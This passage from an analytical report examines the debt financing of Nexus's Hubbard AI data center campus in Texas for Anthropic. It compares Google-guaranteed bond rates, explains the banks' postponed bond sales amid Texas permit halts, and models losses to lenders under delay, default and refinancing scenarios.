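| Cipher, Barber Lake | Fluidstack | Google | $1.7bn | BB- | 7.125% | November 2025 |
| TeraWulf and Fluidstack, Abernathy | Fluidstack | Google | $1.3bn | Junk | 7.25% | December 2025 |
| Fleet, Reno (first sale) | Not named | None reported | $3.8bn | Not announced | 5.875% | February 2026 |
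| Fluidstack and Next Frontier, Meridian Arc | Fluidstack | Google | $5.7bn | BB | 6.25% | April 2026 |
| Hut 8, River Bend | Fluidstack | Google | $3.25bn | BBB- | 6.192% | April 2026 |
| Fleet, Reno (second sale) | Unnamed, rated AA- | None reported | $4.6bn | Not announced | 6.5% | May 2026 |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point | Unnamed, rated AA- or higher | None reported | $4.25bn | Baa2 (equal to BBB) | 6.129% | June 2026 |
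| Cipher, Stingray | Amazon | None reported | $0.8bn | Junk | 6% | June 2026 |
| Applied Digital | CoreWeave | None reported | $1.6bn | Junk | 7% | June 2026 |
| Unnamed developer, Austin | SoftBank unit | None reported | $1.0bn | Junk | About 9% | 2026 |
| Blue Owl affiliate and partners, Virginia | CoreWeave | None reported | $1.1bn | BB- | 9.25% | September 2026 |

CoreWeave, the tenant in two of these deals, rents out AI computing and has a junk rating. The rate for Stingray is the 6% at which the bonds sold, according to SentiSense's *Cipher Digital Pricing $810M Senior Secured Notes Due 2031* (2026). *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 6.25%, the rate the banks proposed to investors the day before the sale.

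The prices support the claim that Google's backing makes debt cheaper. In 2026, every bond on the list with Google's guarantee or a tenant known to have a top rating paid 6.5% or less, while all three with a weaker tenant and no guarantor paid 7% or more.

### The $385 million gap

If Nexus replaced its $14 billion bridge loan with bonds, it would pay $875 million a year in interest at the 6.25% that Meridian Arc paid, or $1.26 billion at the 9% paid in Austin. The $385 million difference is nearly a fifth of the roughly $2 billion a year that Anthropic might pay for the campus on top of fuel and running costs.

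Not all of that gap can be credited to Google, because the two deals differ in other ways. The date alone could account for a gap of this size. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, reported that Applied Digital paid 10% in November 2025 and 7% in June 2026, both times for data centers leased to CoreWeave. The rate fell three percentage points without any new guarantor. Fleet's rate, by contrast, rose between February and May.

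The Meridian Arc sale was also almost six times as large as the Austin one. Investors often accept a lower rate on a large bond because it is easier to sell later. But Nexus's $14 billion is about two and a half times the size of the Meridian Arc sale, and Nexus might have to pay a higher rate to find enough buyers. The developers also differed in experience and financial backing.

The stage of construction matters too, but the difference probably favored Austin, because SoftBank's unit had to start paying rent in December even if the building was unfinished. Investors still wanted 9%. A bond without that protection might have cost even more, so the $385 million could understate the value of a guarantor in this respect.

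### Closer comparisons

Hut 8's two debt sales, made about six weeks apart on similar terms, offer the best comparison between having a strong guarantor and having a strong tenant. At River Bend, Google guaranteed an unrated tenant's lease, while at Beacon Point a top-rated company signed the lease itself. Beacon Point's interest rate was 0.20 percentage points lower relative to US government bonds, which equals $28 million a year on $14 billion of debt.

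Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) says the difference is consistent with investors preferring the direct lease, but notes that the timing and the protections against construction risk also differed. The difference is small, so Google's guarantee gave River Bend most of the benefit of having a top-rated tenant.

For Hubbard, the more useful question is what Anthropic's promise would have cost without Google. Three comparisons give a range:

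| Comparison | Gap in interest rate | Yearly difference on $14bn |
|---|---|---|
| Meridian Arc and Applied Digital, spring 2026 | 0.75 points | $105m |
| The Virginia bonds and the average for similarly rated bonds, September 2026 | About 2.7 points | $378m |
| Parts of Anthropic's $35bn chip financing with and without Broadcom's guarantee | About 2.75 points | $385m |

The first comparison may give too low a figure, because investors were unusually willing to lend to CoreWeave's landlords in June. The second figure, from Wallstreetcn's summary of Bloomberg's report on the Virginia bonds, is probably too high for Anthropic. CoreWeave's second-quarter revenue was about $2.6 billion, less than a quarter of Anthropic's, so investors would probably have charged Anthropic's landlord less.

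The chip financing is the only one of the three that involves Anthropic, and both parts of it have the same date and are backed by the same equipment. But the part without a guarantee is repaid after the rest, so some of its higher rate compensates lenders for that added risk. The guarantor was Broadcom, whose credit differs from Alphabet's.

A gap of one to two points is therefore a reasonable guess for Hubbard, and it gives the $140 million to $280 million a year. The true figure could be outside that range, especially since investors' demands changed by more than two points within a year.

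Google's one-fifth share of the project would cost the other owners about $100 million a year, based on the earlier estimate. The guarantee would save them more than that if it cut the interest rate on $14 billion of borrowing by more than about 0.7 percentage points. They would roughly break even at the 0.75-point saving in the first comparison, and would come out $40 million to $180 million a year ahead at a saving of one to two points.

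### Is the debt easier to raise?

Demand for Google-backed bonds was strong. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion Lake Mariner sale, drawn by Google's backing, which Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) described as a new tool in AI financing. The Meridian Arc sale drew $19 billion of orders for $5.7 billion of bonds, according to *Alphabet-Backed $5.7B Junk Bond Sale Draws $19B Orders*. Investors often order more than they want when they expect a sale to be popular, so these totals overstate how much they would have bought.

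The share of each project's cost that lenders funded is better evidence. Debt covered about 92% of the cost of Meridian Arc, and the owners put in about $505 million, according to New Project Media's *Data center start-up Potentia behind 2.1 GW Indiana project*. If debt had covered only 80%, the owners would have needed about $1.24 billion. At River Bend, debt covered 95% of the cost, according to the law firm Milbank (2026). Lenders would probably not have funded such large shares for an unrated tenant without a guarantor.

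Backing from other large companies has had a similar effect. When Meta sought $26 billion for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, its guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). But in September 2026, the developer CleanSpark had to offer investors large concessions even though Meta was its tenant, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

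### Why guaranteed bonds can still be junk

A rent guarantee leaves bondholders with the risk that the campus is finished late or never, and that risk largely explains the ratings. Fitch rated the Barber Lake bonds BB- because of "elevated completion risk", mainly a tight schedule, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025). At Meridian Arc, Fitch pointed to another tight schedule, a developer and a builder with little data center experience, and a construction contract with no maximum price. Its analysts told New Project Media that Google's guarantee supported the BB rating. The guarantee therefore raised the rating but left it below investment grade.

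A guarantee of rent also does not cover the risk of refinancing. Meridian Arc's first hall should open in July 2027, and its bonds fall due in 2031. Four years of rent could hardly repay $5.7 billion, so the owners will almost certainly have to refinance.

Clifford Chance found that data center bonds usually get a junk rating when a large technology company's support is absent, limited in amount, or delayed until the rent starts. Google's guarantee at Hubbard is reportedly limited and takes effect only on completion, so the junk rating that the Financial Times expected would be typical.

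### What the investment-grade deals did differently

Meridian Arc and River Bend both sold bonds in April 2026, with Fluidstack as tenant and Google as guarantor. River Bend got a rating two steps higher, which shows how much the other terms matter.

| | Meridian Arc | River Bend |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | BB | BBB- |
| Interest rate | 6.25% | 6.192% |
| Length of the bonds | 5 years | 16.5 years |
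| Construction contract | No maximum price | Guaranteed maximum price |
| Share of cost paid with debt | About 92% | 95% |

River Bend's owner got the better rating by capping construction costs and arranging to repay the bonds gradually from the 15-year lease, so that it would never have to refinance them. It did not put in more of its own money. Investors lent for more than three times as long at about the same rate, although they usually charge more for longer loans.

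Gradual repayment takes more cash each year than paying only interest. On $14 billion, equal payments over 15 years at River Bend's rate would be about $1.46 billion a year, compared with $875 million for interest alone at Meridian Arc's rate. A developer may prefer a five-year junk bond because it leaves more cash for the owners at first and lets them refinance at a lower rate once the building is finished. The owners lose out if rates rise or lenders become cautious before they refinance.

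The terms of the lease also affect the rating. Clifford Chance advises developers to get the guarantee when the tenant signs the lease, and to avoid letting the tenant end the lease early without cause. It also recommends limiting how much rent the tenant can withhold when service is poor. Developers have to negotiate these terms before signing, because a tenant has little reason to give up its rights afterwards.

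A bond the size of Hubbard's bridge loan can get an investment-grade rating. KBRA gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of notes for a Michigan campus that Clifford Chance describes as backed by Oracle. A parent company guaranteed that the campus would be finished, and the leases fixed the dates when rent would begin. KBRA expected income to average only 1.14 times the debt payments, so the rating depended more on reliable income than on a large surplus.

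In each of these investment-grade deals, someone other than the bondholders took on much of the construction risk. For Nexus to shift that risk at Hubbard, a builder would have to accept a maximum price for four data centers and a power plant, a stronger company would have to guarantee completion, or Anthropic would have to pay rent from fixed dates even if the buildings were late. No such agreement is public. Anthropic would have had little reason to accept fixed dates, since it might have had to pay for buildings it could not use.

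## Why did the banks postpone selling the debt on?

The banks that lent to Nexus planned for it to repay them within months by selling bonds to investors. On October 28, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the banks had postponed the bond sales. They may spread the sales over the next year, and they are keeping the debt in the meantime.

Since the summer, Texas had stopped approving environmental permits for data centers, and investors had become warier of AI debt. The permit halt is a good explanation for the delay if the Hubbard power plant still needed a permit, but the public evidence conflicts on whether it did. Investors' caution is better documented and is the more likely reason for spreading the sales over a year.

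### Why banks pass on loans they have just made

A bank has to back each loan partly with its shareholders' money, so that losses do not fall on its depositors. That money is limited, so each loan the bank keeps reduces how much more it can lend.

Suppose a bank lends $3 billion to a project like Hubbard and has to back the loan with $300 million of shareholders' money. It earns a one-time fee of 1% for arranging the loan, and each year it earns 2 percentage points more in interest than it pays for its own funds. If it keeps the loan for a year, it earns $30 million in fees and $60 million in interest. If it gets its money back every three months and lends it to a new borrower each time, it earns the same interest but four fees, for a total of $180 million, which is twice as much from the same $300 million.

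Banks also limit how much they lend to any one industry. AI data centers use up those limits quickly because the loans are very large and many depend on the same few tenants. Lending to ten different developers gives a bank little protection if all ten rent to the same company. 董, summarizing the Financial Times report of August 5, wrote that large banks had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on data centers leased to Oracle. That is over three times the bank debt at Hubbard. Selling the Hubbard debt would reduce the banks' exposure to AI and make room for more lending.

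Some banks had turned to risk transfers, in which a bank keeps a loan but pays investors to absorb part of any loss. For example, investors might agree to cover the first $300 million of losses on a $3 billion loan in return for a yearly payment. This lets the bank lend more without selling the loan, but it gives up part of its interest income.

Banks that lend to infrastructure projects are used to financing gas pipelines and airports, and AI developers now want far more money than those borrowers did. The bond market is much larger, because it also draws on insurers, pension funds and investment funds. 董 says it can fund the biggest AI projects faster and more cheaply than banks can. Colliander described the Hubbard plan as a sign that Wall Street's lenders were increasingly unwilling to keep AI infrastructure debt themselves.

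### The sale planned for September

The August plan was to refinance the debt through several bond sales once Nexus had drawn the bank loans. The debt was expected to receive a junk rating. Part of it might go to the leveraged loan market, where investment funds buy loans to borrowers with junk ratings. A borrower can usually repay a leveraged loan early at little cost, while a bond often carries a penalty for early repayment. The option to repay early would suit Nexus, which could expect to borrow more cheaply once the buildings are finished.

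According to later reporting, $5 billion to $7 billion of bonds were meant to be sold in September. A sale of that size was possible in principle, since investors had bought $5.7 billion of Google-backed bonds for the Meridian Arc data center in April. But it would have repaid only 36% to 50% of the banks' $14 billion bridge loan.

In a bond sale, the borrower issues new bonds and uses the money to repay the banks' loans, although press reports describe this as the banks selling the debt. Suppose a $100 million loan pays 6% for five years, and investors now want 7%. If the bank sells the loan itself, it will get only about $96 million. If the borrower instead issues a new bond at 7%, the bank gets its full $100 million and the borrower pays an extra $1 million a year. Nexus therefore had at least as much reason as the banks to avoid selling bonds in a month when investors wanted higher rates.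 The banks may also have had money at stake, because lenders who arrange a bridge loan sometimes promise the borrower a maximum rate on the later bonds and cover the extra cost if investors demand more. It is not public whether the banks did so at Hubbard.

Nexus may not have needed the bond money in September. If it was spending Eagle Point's $1.3 billion and its owners' money first, it would have drawn little from the banks by then. Paying 7% on $6 billion of bonds while earning 4% on the cash until builders needed it would have cost Nexus $15 million a month, minus whatever fee the banks charged for keeping their money available. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the banks knew the construction schedule when they made their plan.

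*Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nexus also had to get a credit rating before it could sell high-yield bonds. The article came out on August 20, so a September sale left the rating agency only a few weeks to assess four data centers, a power plant and Google's guarantee. The rating process may therefore explain some of the delay.

### What Texas stopped

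On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers proposed for connection to the state's power grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). He told the Public Utility Commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the nonprofit that runs the main grid, to approve no more data center connections until they had collected information on each project's water use, cooling, tax breaks and owners.

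The order reversed Abbott's policy of the year before, when he had courted large AI projects and called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development. By August, developers had asked to connect as much as 474 gigawatts of projects to the ERCOT grid, more than five times its record demand, according to *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026). Most will probably never be built, but many voters objected to having data centers and power lines near their homes. Abbott was running for re-election in November, and one poll put him only 1 percentage point ahead of his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa.

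The order set no end date. ERCOT had already planned to audit some of the projects, but the governor changed the timetable and added requirements (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, August 14, 2026). ERCOT said the audit could take months (KWBU, *ERCOT says governor's data center audit could take months to complete*, August 19, 2026).

On September 21, Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits. He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air and water permits, to approve none for data centers until two audits were complete. ERCOT was responsible for one and the Texas Water Development Board for the other. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reported that the commission would have to consider the audit results when deciding future applications.

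The commission kept working on data center permits during the halt. FracTracker, an oil and gas monitoring group, and the consumer group Public Citizen counted 35 steps it took in the following weeks. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that the commission fast-tracked 14 permits or assigned engineers to them, approved stormwater coverage for 11, certified emissions estimates for seven and published notices for three. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them, and that the commission had approved none. The two sides may disagree about whether stormwater coverage counts as a permit. In either case, the commission could process a developer's application but not complete it.

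### Do the orders reach a campus that makes its own power?

The August order should not affect Hubbard directly, because the campus will generate its own electricity and does not need ERCOT's approval to use it. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers could face delays but that many other projects fell outside the directive. Hubbard appears to be one of those other projects, unless Nexus later wants a backup grid connection.

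The order may even have helped Nexus. If rival sites have to wait for a grid connection, a campus with its own power plant becomes more valuable to tenants. The lenders also seem not to have been worried, since they completed the financing for the first phase after the order.

The September order was more serious for a project like this one. A large gas plant needs a state air permit, normally before work on the generators begins. Baddour notes that the affected permits are for gas plants that serve data centers, and that developers intend all of the largest gas plants now proposed in Texas for such sites. Developers who had planned their own plants to avoid the grid were therefore exposed to the order if they still lacked a permit. The lenders' confidence in August predates the order by a month, so it doesn't show how they judged this risk.

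It is unclear whether Nexus still needed a permit. It had called the campus fully permitted in March, but Baxtel's directory still listed the gas plant's air permit as pending. BTW Media warned around August 1 that reports of a 1.6-gigawatt plant did not prove that it had permits. The commission's own records would settle the question, and the answer makes a large difference:

| The plant's air permit on September 21 | Direct effect of the order on Hubbard |
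|---|---|
| Issued for the full 1.6 gigawatts | None on the four planned buildings |
| Issued for about 600 megawatts, with an increase pending | The first building can run, but the others have to wait |
| Not yet issued | No building can run on the plant until the halt ends |

The middle case would reconcile the conflicting descriptions. A 600-megawatt plant could power one 400-megawatt building with some capacity to spare. If each building brings in a quarter of the roughly $2 billion a year that Anthropic might pay beyond fuel and running costs, one building would bring in about $500 million a year, less than the $910 million in annual interest on $14 billion at 6.5%. A bond buyer would therefore want to know which row of the table applies.

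The last row is the least likely, because the banks probably wouldn't have agreed to lend in August without the main permits. They might still have accepted a pending increase, since the application would have looked routine before September.

If Nexus did have an application pending, September and October were bad months to sell a bond. The commission's interim executive director, Steven Schar, wrote on October 19 that staff were still screening applications to see which ones the order covered. That was four weeks after the order and nine days before Bloomberg reported the postponement. Until they finished, Nexus could not have told investors whether the halt applied to its plant or when it would end.

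Even if Nexus had every permit, it would have had to convince investors that Texas would not interfere with the campus during the life of the bonds. Nexus might need to change its permits as the project develops, and it holds land for a second campus. The governor had reversed his policy within a year and could do so again, and an election was coming.

Abbott lost that election. Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that state regulators had begun reviewing data center permits again by November 18. This was good news for developers, although Abbott's office had said in October that his order never stopped reviews. The timing of a pending application depends on when approvals resume. On November 20, Scott (2026) reported in *Data Center Moratorium Threats Cloud Energy Plays* that the governors-elect of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had each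 called for a moratorium on new data centers.

It is hard to judge how a Texas moratorium would affect Hubbard. In August, Hinojosa called for one lasting until the state legislature reconvened. The legislature meets in January 2027, shortly before the next governor takes office, so a moratorium under the new governor would need a different end date. A ban on new data centers would probably spare the first two Hubbard buildings, which state records list as started in January and June 2026. The third and fourth would be more exposed to a ban if their construction has not begun.

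### How wary had investors become?

Buyers of AI debt had reasons for caution unrelated to Texas politics. The most useful evidence is the $5 billion debt sale in mid-October for Volta's Anthropic-backed project in Norway, which DiMauro and Hoffman reported had high interest rates and a credit-rating provision. Such a provision typically raises the interest rate if a rating falls short of an agreed level. The Volta debt was about as large as the bonds Nexus had planned for September and also depended on Anthropic, but Texas officials had no say over the project.

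The Volta deal is only partly comparable. Google's guarantee at Hubbard should make investors less worried about Anthropic's credit, at least once the buildings are finished, and the public summary of the Volta deal mentions no such guarantor. Volta's bankers also went ahead with their sale, which suggests that in October a borrower could still raise billions of dollars for an Anthropic project if it paid investors enough.

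Investors had also been demanding higher returns on projects with their own power plants. According to 董, Meta had to offer a higher return on a data center project called Walleye because of the extra risk. This may have made the Hubbard bonds look expensive to issue even before the market worsened.

On September 25, Peck (2026) reported in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that Oracle's difficulties had revived concern about data center debt. This was four days after Abbott's order on permits, so the timing of the postponement cannot show whether the order or Oracle's difficulties mattered more.

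Anthropic was also about to ask investors for more money. In October, banks were preparing $60 billion of financing for its chips, more than four times the Hubbard bridge loan. Investors, like banks, limit how much they lend against any one company's promises to pay. A fund that bought the chip debt would have less room for bonds that depended on Anthropic's rent. Google's guarantee might have eased this problem, but many of the same investors had already bought other bonds backed by Google.

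Another sign of caution followed Bloomberg's report. On November 6, *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) described an unnamed seller's attempt to dispose of about $500 million of data center loans. The dozen loans averaged about $42 million, which suggests that the seller held small parts of much larger loans. One was connected to a site in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, where Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, a statement that events outside its control may prevent it from meeting its obligations. The seller was offering these loans in the same market that Nexus would need, though the amount is tiny beside the Hubbard debt and an investor can have many reasons to sell.

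*Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* is more directly relevant but less reliable. It was published on November 9 by The Culled Criterion, a news site that uses AI to help write its articles. It summarized a Reuters report that banks and loan investors were tightening terms for AI borrowers, even where large technology companies guaranteed repayment. The article linked the change to a fall in technology shares, losses on CoreWeave's bonds and the backlash against data centers in the midterm elections. If the summary is right, Google's guarantee would not have protected Nexus from the worse market.

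### Which explanation fits better?

Wary investors usually ask for a higher interest rate, and borrowers who need the money pay it. An owner of data centers leased to CoreWeave sold bonds at 9.25% in September, and Volta's lenders wanted high rates in October. It is harder to set a rate that makes up for a missing permit, because investors cannot easily estimate how long a political halt will last or how much rent will be lost, so sellers often wait for a decision on the permit. The September order therefore better explains why the banks missed the first sale altogether, but only if Nexus still needed a permit.

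If the campus was fully permitted, as Nexus had said, the order did not affect the first phase, and market conditions are the main explanation for the delay. Nexus did not urgently need the bond money because banks had already committed funds, so it could wait for a lower rate.

Investor caution also explains spreading the sales over a year better than a permit problem does. If the audits had been the only obstacle, the banks could have waited for them to finish and then carried out the original plan. Smaller sales over a longer period make sense if the banks doubted how much AI debt investors would buy at once. However, the August plan already involved several sales, so the change may be smaller than it seems.

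Both causes probably contributed. A fund manager who already held a lot of AI debt could easily have cited the Texas order as a reason to refuse more debt, even after reading that the campus had its own power. Which cause mattered more depends mostly on the air permit.

### What waiting changes

If the banks sell $14 billion of bonds in four equal parts over a year, each sale will be $3.5 billion. Investors have bought several data center bonds of about that size, including $3.25 billion for Hut 8's River Bend campus in April. Smaller sales also let Nexus stop if rates rise and continue if they fall.

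The bonds should also become safer with time. If the last sale takes place in October 2027, when the first building is due, that building will be nearly finished when investors buy, instead of a year from completion. Google's guarantee might also be about to take effect for it. If construction goes well, later bonds could get a better rating than the September bonds would have had. Until they sell the debt, the banks carry construction risk that they had intended to pass to investors.

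Waiting would raise Nexus's interest costs if its bridge loan follows common practice, in which banks increase the rate every few months to encourage the borrower to refinance. If the rate rose by half a percentage point every three months, Nexus would pay about $105 million extra in the first year on $14 billion of fully drawn debt, or less if it had drawn only part of the loan. Without an extension, Nexus can wait only until the bridge loan matures, and that date is also not public.

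Investors will also know much more about Anthropic in 2027 than they would have if the debt had been sold in September. The company published its first detailed accounts two days before Bloomberg reported the delay, and its share sales followed in November. No report gives this as a reason for the postponement, but it strengthens the case for a sale in 2027, especially if one of the three largest rating agencies has rated Anthropic by then.

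By early December 2026, neither a rating for the Hubbard bonds nor a new sale date appeared to be public. The rating will probably come first, and the agency will have to judge whether the power plant's permits are complete before giving one.

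## Who loses money if the project goes wrong?

Nexus's owners would lose money first, then Eagle Point and the other HoldCo investors, and then the banks or anyone who has bought the debt from them. Google pays only if Anthropic defaults after the campus opens.

Suppose, as before, that Anthropic pays $2 billion a year on top of fuel and running costs, and that the project company owes $1.36 billion a year on $15 billion of 20-year senior debt.

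### The buildings open late or cost too much

Until the campus opens, Nexus has no rent and no help from Google, so it has to pay for any delay with money it has already raised. If the $14 billion bridge loan were fully drawn at 6.5% interest, a six-month delay would cost about $455 million. The revolving credit facility of about $1 billion could cover that if Nexus had not already used it. But a 10% overrun on a $16 billion project would cost $1.6 billion, which is more than the whole facility.

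The builder would pay part of the extra cost if its contract set a maximum price or a penalty for finishing late, but no such contract is public. Without such terms, the owners would have to find more cash, or walk away and lose only what they have already invested.

Banks typically stop paying out a construction loan when the remaining money won't cover the remaining work, but they rarely want to abandon the building. Suppose the campus would sell for $10 billion unfinished or $15 billion finished, and finishing it would cost $2 billion. The banks would be $3 billion better off lending the $2 billion than selling at once. They would probably finish the campus and make the owners and HoldCo investors give up part of their claims in return.

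A worse outcome for the banks would be a delay long enough for Anthropic to cancel its leases. *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic negotiated the right to leave another project, which the young cloud company Nscale is developing, if the funding misses a deadline. It is not known whether the Hubbard leases contain a similar right. If they do and Anthropic used it, Anthropic would not be in default, so Google would owe nothing and the banks would have an unfinished campus with no tenant or guarantor.

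Texas could cause such a delay. In October the state's environmental commission said it had suspended stormwater permits it had approved for data centers after the governor's order, according to Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. Builders need these permits before they clear and grade a large site. Permit reviews have since resumed, but governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged a new moratorium for January, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). That moratorium could delay the third and fourth Hubbard buildings if Nexus needs permits for them.

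Suppose, using invented figures, that the banks have lent $15 billion, the HoldCo investors have lent $1.3 billion, and the owners have put in $2 billion. If a forced sale of the unfinished campus raises $10 billion, the banks get back two thirds of their money and lose $5 billion. The HoldCo investors and the owners lose everything because the banks are repaid first.

Anthropic would lose little money in this case, but it would have to find computing capacity elsewhere, perhaps at the high short-notice prices that pushed it into an operating loss in the third quarter. Google would lose its expected share of the project and have to wait longer to sell the chips.

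### Anthropic stops paying after the campus opens

US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt tenant give up a lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth. Even if the whole $2 billion a year counted as rent, the project company could claim no more than about $6 billion plus arrears. Other unsecured creditors would also have claims on whatever Anthropic had left, so the lenders would depend heavily on Google.

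Google's guarantee has a limit, and the table shows why the size of that limit matters. The table uses the same invented debts and $10 billion sale price, so only the guarantee changes, although in practice a finished campus would probably sell for more than an unfinished one. The guarantor makes a single payment and covers only the senior debt.

| | Unfinished, no guarantee yet | Finished, guarantee capped at $3bn | Finished, guarantee capped at $6bn |
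|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the campus | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| Guarantor pays | nothing | $3bn | $5bn |
| Banks lose | $5bn | $2bn | nothing |
| HoldCo investors lose | $1.3bn | $1.3bn | $1.3bn |
| Owners lose | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn |

With the higher cap, the guarantor stops paying at $5 billion because that repays the banks in full. The HoldCo investors gain nothing from either guarantee.

Google might instead pay year by year, as the rent falls due. Suppose its limit were $15 billion in total, the same as the senior debt, and Anthropic defaulted as soon as the campus was finished. Google would pay $1.36 billion a year and reach the limit after 11 years. The lenders would still be owed about $9 billion, because most of Google's money would have gone toward interest. A guarantee as large as the debt therefore fully protects the lenders only if Google can be made to pay early or the lenders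 find another tenant.

### The bridge loan falls due while bond buyers stay away

Nexus could also fail to repay the banks even if the buildings were finished on time and Anthropic paid its rent in full. The banks have postponed the bond sales that were supposed to repay them, and Google's guarantee of the rent doesn't oblige it to repay a loan that Nexus can't refinance.

The banks would then have the right to seize the project, but they would probably extend the loan at a higher rate, because few investors who were refusing to buy the bonds would offer a good price for the campus. The owners and HoldCo investors would bear the cost of the extension, since higher interest leaves less cash for them. The table shows what happens if Nexus eventually replaces the bank loans with $15 billion of 20-year debt at different rates. In every row, Anthropic pays $2 billion, the HoldCo loan has a 12%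 interest rate, and the senior lenders again release cash only if income is at least 1.2 times the payments due to them.

| Interest rate on the senior debt | Senior lenders get | HoldCo investors get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | $1.36bn | $0.16bn | $0.48bn |
| 9% | $1.64bn | $0.16bn | $0.20bn |
| 10% | $1.76bn | nothing | nothing |

Payments to the HoldCo investors stop once the interest rate reaches about 9.2%. At 10%, the project company still has $240 million left over but has to keep it. A rate this high is possible, since the Virginia data center leased to CoreWeave had to pay 9.25% in September, although Hubbard should pay less because it has a guarantor.

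Lenders' opinions of AI companies can also change quickly. According to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026), CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18%. Citi and JPMorgan were also reportedly trying to sell portfolios of AI-related loans, according to the same article. Banks that want to lend less to AI would be reluctant to extend a $14 billion loan, but they would have few better choices.

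Extending the bridge loan would be harder if it fell due before the first building opened. Nexus would have no rental income to pay the interest, so the banks would have to lend it more or ask the owners for cash. Google might help, since it wants the campus for its chips, but it could demand a larger share of the project in return.

### The gas plant fails or fuel becomes expensive

A finished building without electricity probably earns no rent. In October 2025, the protection Morgan Stanley most wanted in data center bonds was for rent to start when the developer hands over the building, whether or not there is power. Only one of 20 junk-rated data center bonds has this protection, according to 新浪网's *摩根士丹利：蓝潮冻结数据中心建设* (2026), a reposted blog commentary. That makes it unlikely that Anthropic agreed to such a term at Hubbard.

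If the lease lets Anthropic withhold rent during a power failure, Google owes nothing either. Insurance and the equipment makers' warranties might cover some of the repairs and lost rent for a limited time. The owners and HoldCo investors would bear the remaining losses first, then the senior lenders if the reserves ran out.

The plant is unlikely to break down all at once, because it will combine turbines, engines and batteries, according to Baxtel. If a quarter of the campus had no power for a year and Anthropic withheld a quarter of its payments, the project company would still receive $1.5 billion and could pay its senior lenders in full, but the HoldCo investors and owners would get nothing. Losing the gas supply would be worse, because every generator runs on gas. In February 2021, a winter storm caused gas wells and power plants across Texas to freeze and fail at the same time.

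A grid connection would help. According to a listing on AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools, the campus stays connected to the grid but doesn't rely on it as its main supply. The listing may be out of date, since it gives the old 600-megawatt size. A connection able to power the whole 1.6-gigawatt campus would be hard to get because so many other projects are waiting to connect to the Texas grid.

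Anthropic would bear most of the cost of expensive fuel if the Hubbard contract passes that cost on, as its contracts at other planned gas-powered sites do. Energy prices have risen since July, partly because of the conflict in the Middle East, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Texas gas prices depend less on world markets than European prices do, although US exports connect Texas to those markets.

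High gas prices could still hurt the lenders after a default, because a new tenant would consider the site's total cost and offer less rent if power were expensive. On the earlier estimate of 90 million MMBtu a year, a gas price increase of $3 per MMBtu would add $270 million to the tenant's yearly bill. Anthropic's payments exceed those due to the senior lenders by $640 million a year. If the new tenant deducted the full $270 million from its offer, more than 40% of that margin would be gone.

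### Google's many roles

Google owns part of Anthropic, designs the chips, guarantees some of the payments and expects to own a fifth of the project. Critics call such arrangements circular, because a supplier funds a customer and gets the money back as sales. Those sales make both companies look more valuable, which helps them raise more money. If the supplier stopped funding the customer, some of the demand could disappear.

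Morgan Stanley, like Google, has more than one interest at Hubbard. It led the banks on the Hubbard loan while also working as a lead banker on Anthropic's share sale (Park, 2026, *Anthropic Can’t Self-Fund Infrastructure Despite a $965 Billion Valuation*). It earned fees from both, so it had a reason to present Anthropic's finances favorably. It also had its own money at risk until it could pass the loan on.

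Guarantees make lenders more comfortable, but they also concentrate the risk in fewer companies, as The Next Web noted. Google's exposure to Anthropic could grow well beyond Hubbard, since Anthropic has discussed Google's support for leases at more than a dozen other sites. If Google guaranteed those leases too and Anthropic failed, Google could face claims on many of them at once.

Nvidia may soon take on similar risks. It was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for Nscale's 460-megawatt data center for Anthropic, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project*. If that deal goes ahead, Google, Nvidia and Broadcom could all have to pay on Anthropic's behalf in the same year.

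### The Bank of England's warning

On November 26, 2026, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that growing connections between lenders, suppliers and customers make trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the financing is opaque partly because separate companies do some of the borrowing, relying on leases and guarantees from the largest cloud companies. The company that owns the Hubbard campus borrows this way.

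The Bank added up the existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees of six large companies, including Alphabet, and got just over $4 trillion. Faisal stressed that this total isn't an estimate of losses. The senior debt at Hubbard equals less than 0.4% of the $4 trillion, so a failure there would not threaten the financial system by itself.

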